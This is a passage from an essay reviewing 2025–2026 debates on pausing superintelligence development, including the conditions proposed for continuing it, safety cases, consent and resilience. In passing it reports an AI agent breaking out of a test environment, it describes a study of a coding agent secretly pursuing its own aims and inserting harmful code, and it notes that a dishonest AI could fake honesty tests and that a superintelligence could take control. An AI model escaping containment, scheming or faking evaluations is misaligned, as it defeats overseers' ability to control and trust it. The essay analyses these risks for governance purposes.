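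Unsettled disputes don't justify even odds any more than other odds, but Irving's case for a pause hardly depends on the figure and would be much the same at 10 percent. It depends more on his claim that people must decide before the main disputes are settled and can't reverse a wrong decision. Cowen began from a similar admission of ignorance and concluded that society should go ahead. Irving's argument is stronger as long as people can end a pause when they learn more but can't undo the loss of a war with superintelligence. It is weaker if the disputes would stay unsettled however long people waited, because a pause would then have no natural end.

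On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. People also disagreed about whether to restrict future models to internal use. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were, and researchers feared the executives would choose profits over safety.

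OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Pachocki, its chief scientist, had already proposed limits on AI development for the whole industry. Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and it mentioned the delayed pretraining run.

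Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what most employees at two large companies think. But in the replies she printed, neither company said that the unreleased models were safe. Both promised to be careful, which has some value, and Anthropic has lost some time by being careful. The people at risk still have to trust promises they can't check, and competition gives the companies a reason to break them. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how AI is used. Häggström thinks that should mean getting the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

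### Newport's objection

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport thinks both the companies and their frightened employees are mistaken about what they are building. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (10 September 2026), he says that nobody knows how to make superintelligence or whether it is possible. He thinks building it would take many more key inventions, and that making large language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that AI will make those inventions itself as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

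Progress in the following months is strong evidence against Newport's confidence. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Large language models have done work that the best human specialists could not do. Amodei also says that AI is already starting to speed up AI research across the industry, though Newport saw his account of this only as a way of avoiding technical details.

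Newport's claim that these companies are unable to build superintelligence is hard to hold with confidence, because their method has just produced results few people expected so soon. He could still be right that superintelligence is far off. Computers can check mathematical proofs, so a model can practise on them and receive a clear signal when it succeeds, but running a company or choosing a good goal gives no such signal. Mills also reports that even the strongest internal models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field.

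His other argument, which doesn't depend on that forecast, is that people who believe humanity's fate rests on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He considers OpenAI's summer experiments negligent for this reason. He compares them to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects the resulting harm to be more attacks on computer systems, not extinction.

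Newport wants governments to intervene too, although he thinks the employees' fears are absurd. He points out that systems that study proteins or drive cars have little to do with large language models, so restraining OpenAI and Anthropic would not affect much of AI research. If he is right about superintelligence, the companies are risking other people's safety for a prize that doesn't exist. They also lose their main excuse, that a careless rival would otherwise build a dangerous machine first.

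## Proposals to make safety a condition of going further, 2025 to 2026

The companies building advanced AI promise to be careful, but outsiders can't enforce those promises. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and some of the companies have proposed making developers meet conditions before they go further. The proposals differ in what developers must show, who judges it and whether work may continue in the meantime.

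These details matter because the evidence about superintelligence may stay inconclusive for years, and until that changes, the side with the burden of proof can't meet it. If critics must first prove danger, as Robert Kehoe insisted for leaded petrol, companies may build superintelligence before anyone has the proof. Requiring builders to prove safety first may instead make them wait for decades.

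### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

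Other campaigns have taken up the idea. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* contains nearly the same condition, but it requires consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, while the original requires consensus that it "will" be. The original is stricter because scientists might agree that a careful team could build superintelligence safely and still doubt that the companies in the race would do so.

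Both versions put the burden of proof on the builder, much as the World Charter for Nature does. Neither specifies how many scientists must agree, which ones count, or how small the remaining risk must be. The choice of scientists matters because they may work for the builder. Most of the experts whose reviews declared the Large Hadron Collider safe worked for the laboratory that wanted to run it, and many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies building it.

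It is also hard to tell when a company would be breaking the ban. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they could break it without knowing. A workable rule needs to be based on something inspectors can measure before training.

### A treaty to control chips

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty that would control computing power by putting the world's advanced AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest letting no one keep more than about eight of the best 2024 chips outside the monitored sites. They would also ban publishing more efficient training methods, because these would let people do more with fewer chips. As a last resort, the treaty's members would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre.

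In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times that many to train GPT-4 in 2022.

No company could get an exemption from such a treaty by presenting a good safety argument next year. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity might be able to build superintelligence safely, but only with a lot more time.

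The supplement also responds to people who hear hopeful and frightening stories about AI and settle on a probability somewhere in between. Suppose someone predicts that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone could write hundreds of stories that end this way, but the prediction would still be absurd, because something so specific would happen only if someone powerful wanted it to. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good future with superintelligence is similarly specific.

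They are right that counting stories proves nothing. But AI developers are trying to hit the narrow target, which nobody is doing for purple whales, so the comparison works only if current training methods give developers very little control over what an AI system ends up pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this, but many people who build these systems think they have more control.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone who thinks extinction is as likely as not has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. This is more persuasive than their confident forecast, but it doesn't follow from the odds alone. In the earlier gamble, where a project turns a world worth 100 into one worth either 200 or 0, someone who goes by expected value would be indifferent at even odds. The case for stopping at those odds depends on giving ruin extra weight or on learning something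 useful during the delay.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI's leaders want to keep building, but in stages. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and loosen them as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place", as quoted by Downes (2026).

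They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word fragment. Its *loss* is its average surprise at the fragment that actually comes next, and

perplexity = e^loss

where e is about 2.718. A model that always gave the correct fragment a 50 percent chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower scores are better.

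OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, which is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Nobody could have predicted from the perplexity alone that the models would produce new mathematics, and it is equally hard to predict which dangerous abilities will come with the next small fall.

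*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a fair description of what they have published so far. However, OpenAI says that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. Publishing its perplexity scores also helped its rivals by giving them what its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure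 of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. He warned that relying more heavily on reinforcement learning might be more dangerous.

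The Rupture Brief gives the example of OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference comes from training that perplexity does not measure. Each company also tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Freely downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Stretching a year's progress over two years would still be useful, but progress would not stop. Companies might also improve the later stages of training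 faster once they had no other way to compete.

OpenAI's two essays on the limits don't mention outside checks, but Kaplan's reply does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk staff. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. This would be a clear improvement on leaded petrol, where the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors did or paid for all the research. But Anthropic could presumably remove the evaluators unless a law required it to keep them.

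| Proposal | What must be shown | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | That superintelligence will be developed safely and that the public wants it | Scientists and the public, by an unstated procedure | Nobody develops superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | No fixed test | The governments in the treaty | Large training runs stop |
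| OpenAI's limits | That safeguards are sufficient for the next step | Not stated | Development continues up to each limit |

### What "enough understanding" could mean

People can use a technology responsibly without fully understanding it if what they don't know couldn't change their decision about using it. Doctors gave patients general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how the drugs worked, because they knew which doses were safe and could watch the patient.

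One way to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because models' new abilities make them hard to write as rigorously as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

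A safety case can also be convincing even if the person who signs it does not understand it. This is more likely if staff are in a hurry or an AI system wrote the document. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method for checking this understanding.

Their method requires the person deciding to understand the argument that the system is safe, the system and the setting it will operate in, the decision and the consequences if it is wrong, and why this is the right decision to consider. Someone who doesn't understand the last point may fail altogether. For example, a manager might fully understand the case for releasing a model publicly when the more important decision was whether to train it.

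Experts first write an "Understanding Basis", which explains why the available understanding is good enough. They check that the safety argument is consistent and based on evidence, compare it with knowledge from other fields, and explain any surprises. They also look for simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth to be useful, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods".

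Assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch was a good simplification because it exaggerated the danger of igniting the atmosphere. The Castle Bravo designers made a bad one when they assumed that lithium-7 was nearly inert, which led them to underestimate the bomb's yield.

The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", claiming to understand enough to make this decision. To support the claim, they must be able to reason through the safety argument, explain it, predict what would weaken it, challenge it and revise it. Suggested tests include defending the argument without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-written reasoning. Decision-makers may rely on experts for parts they can't follow, but they must list those parts and justify trusting the experts.

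The statement also lists everything the decision-maker does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. The decision-maker can leave gaps that don't affect the decision, but for any other gap must fill it, give good reasons for trusting someone who understands the matter, or decline to decide.

This goes further than admitting ignorance, which AI companies already do. The missing plan for aligning superintelligence that Hubinger described would appear on such a list as a gap on which the decision to build it depends. But a list can only include gaps that somebody has noticed. The designers of Castle Bravo would probably have left out lithium-7, because they thought they understood it. Barrett and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having people go through the argument with a fixed set of prompts, and by treating a feeling of unease as a reason to look further.

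### Two trials of the method

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants programmers to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. They studied the risk that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims and put harmful code into the robots. A team of four played the experts and the decision-makers over 12 weeks.

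The team began with a real safety case from Google DeepMind, but it didn't suit RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight, and only addressed severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team could not make a case for using the agent throughout the company, so it restricted the plan to product development, added controls, and finally changed the decision from deploying the agent to paying for more safety work and gathering evidence.

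The second trial, which was only a sketch, applied the method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Because no superintelligence exists to examine, the team had to reason about a general kind of system and rely more on theory and indirect evidence. They still identified parts of the argument with weaker support.

The first trial is encouraging because the method changed the decision instead of just adding paperwork. But RobotCorp was imaginary, so nobody lost money or a lead over a competitor by waiting, and the team had too little evidence about the new controls to check them fully. The people who developed the method also helped to run the trials. Most importantly, they had not yet given anyone the tests they wrote for decision-makers, so nobody knows whether those tests can distinguish an executive who understands a safety case from one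 who has rehearsed the answers.

Barrett and colleagues also ask how long a chain of trust can be. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If the engineers rely on an AI system, perhaps nobody in the chain understands the argument.

### Consent

A developer who understands a danger well may still have no right to impose it on others. Doctors must get a patient's informed consent before an operation, and Häggström considers whether AI companies should need the same from everyone they put at risk. He discusses Hansson's objection that giving everyone a veto would block almost every large project. Even if only one person in a million objected to superintelligence, there would be about 8,000 vetoes. But if less than unanimity is enough, some people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed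 consent.

A universal veto has a further problem when waiting also leads to deaths. If a healthy 20-year-old could veto building superintelligence, a dying patient could claim the same right to veto the delay, and neither building nor waiting would be permitted.

Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that no such elections existed. He thinks this consent is necessary even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, because success would transform jobs and every other part of society. Voters in the minority would still not have consented, but democracies already make decisions about war this way. A bigger difficulty is that elections are national, so voters in the United States can influence the leading American companies, while people in Kenya or Brazil would face the same risk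 without a vote.

OpenAI had accepted the principle by 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that OpenAI did not yet know how to arrange this. In November 2026, according to Constantin, Altman and Brockman again wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

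In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is "proven safe and controllable", or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 percent combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban, and "proven" may mean anything from a few good tests to near certainty.

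In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose faster development. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. These results show broad support for caution in the United States, but they don't measure how many people would give up a cure for cancer to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 percent.

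Petitions are weaker evidence of what most people want, because only supporters sign them. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, promoted by popular video makers, asks people to support "a global slowdown through international agreements". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) at least shows that concern crosses political lines, since its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

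### Can anyone prove that AI is safe?

Häggström wants developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before they release it, but he doesn't ask for certainty. He writes that a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation would hardly be worth worrying about. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he thinks needs very serious weight but doesn't treat as decisive. The most common objection to putting the burden of proof on builders, that nobody can prove a new technology completely safe, therefore doesn't apply to his proposal. The Philippine court that stopped Golden Rice for lack of "full scientific certainty" showed how unreasonable a standard of complete safety can be.

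Even a limit of one in a million would be very hard to verify by testing. If each trial has a chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of completing n independent trials safely is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p of a failure in each trial is one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 percent only after about three million trials. A developer would therefore need three million safe trials in a row, under conditions resembling real use, to be reasonably confident that the risk was below one in a million. Häggström adds that testing an AI system for honesty is circular if a dishonest system can fake the results.

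Tests that can show a model is too weak to be dangerous are also running out. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by putting an upper limit on the risk. If a model fails a hacking test, for example, it probably can't carry out a harder attack. Once models pass the hardest available tests, their scores no longer put an upper limit on the risk.

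Aircraft makers can't prove safety through test flights alone either. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours, and no maker flies a new model that long before selling it. Engineers instead combine tests of the parts with an understanding of how they fail. AI developers would need a comparable understanding of how their models work, and they don't have one yet. That is a good reason to doubt they could meet the burden of proof soon, but it doesn't show that the burden is unfair.

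### Would a ban just move the work elsewhere?

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because, if only one country banned advanced AI, its developers could move abroad or lose their lead to foreign rivals. A treaty would be easier to enforce than most bans on research, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that AI needs, and large data centres are hard to hide. But the limits on computing power would have to tighten as training methods improved, and inspectors would need access to sites that governments consider vital to their security.

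A poorly designed ban could also increase the danger. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred support a ban on research into dangerous AI, but warn against banning only its use. Investors could keep paying for research while they waited for the ban to end, and companies would then release much stronger models all at once, without the experience gained from gradual use. Bostrom similarly warns about pauses during which the underlying technology keeps improving. Sterri and Skjelbred think any lasting ban needs years of political support, and suggest this support might come from workers who lose their jobs to AI. They consider letting automation go faster to provoke a backlash, a strategy they admit is "ethically dubious".

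Companies that agree to slow down without a treaty may be breaking competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case may be weak, because supporting a policy in public is very different from making a secret deal. But safety is not an automatic defence for companies that do make an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

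Pachocki's version of the limits may be legally safer because each company would adopt them individually. But if the companies discussed the limits first, a court might still find that they had made an agreement. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid the problem. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in November.

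### Preparing society instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into preparing society for whatever AI brings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They favour reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

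Narayanan and Kapoor had explained part of the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and web browsers have more context, so they are better places to stop the fraud. These defences also work against models whose makers ignore every safety rule.

People can start building resilience without first agreeing about superintelligence. Secure hospital computers and early detection of new diseases are useful whether AI turns out to be dangerous or disappointing. Resilience also worked, slowly, against leaded petrol and CFCs, because society survived long enough to measure the damage and change course. Resilience would do little against a superintelligence that had already taken control. Someone who thinks that outcome is a serious possibility has good reason to support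 resilience, but also needs a way to stop development before it happens.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want governments to plan for several possible futures and decide in advance which events should make them reconsider. Their examples include AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Deciding early would prevent officials from raising the threshold each time AI reached it. But reaching a trigger would lead only to a reassessment, not a halt in development. Sarma and colleagues also warn that much of the preparation may come too late if AI that matches people at most valuable work arrives within a few years.
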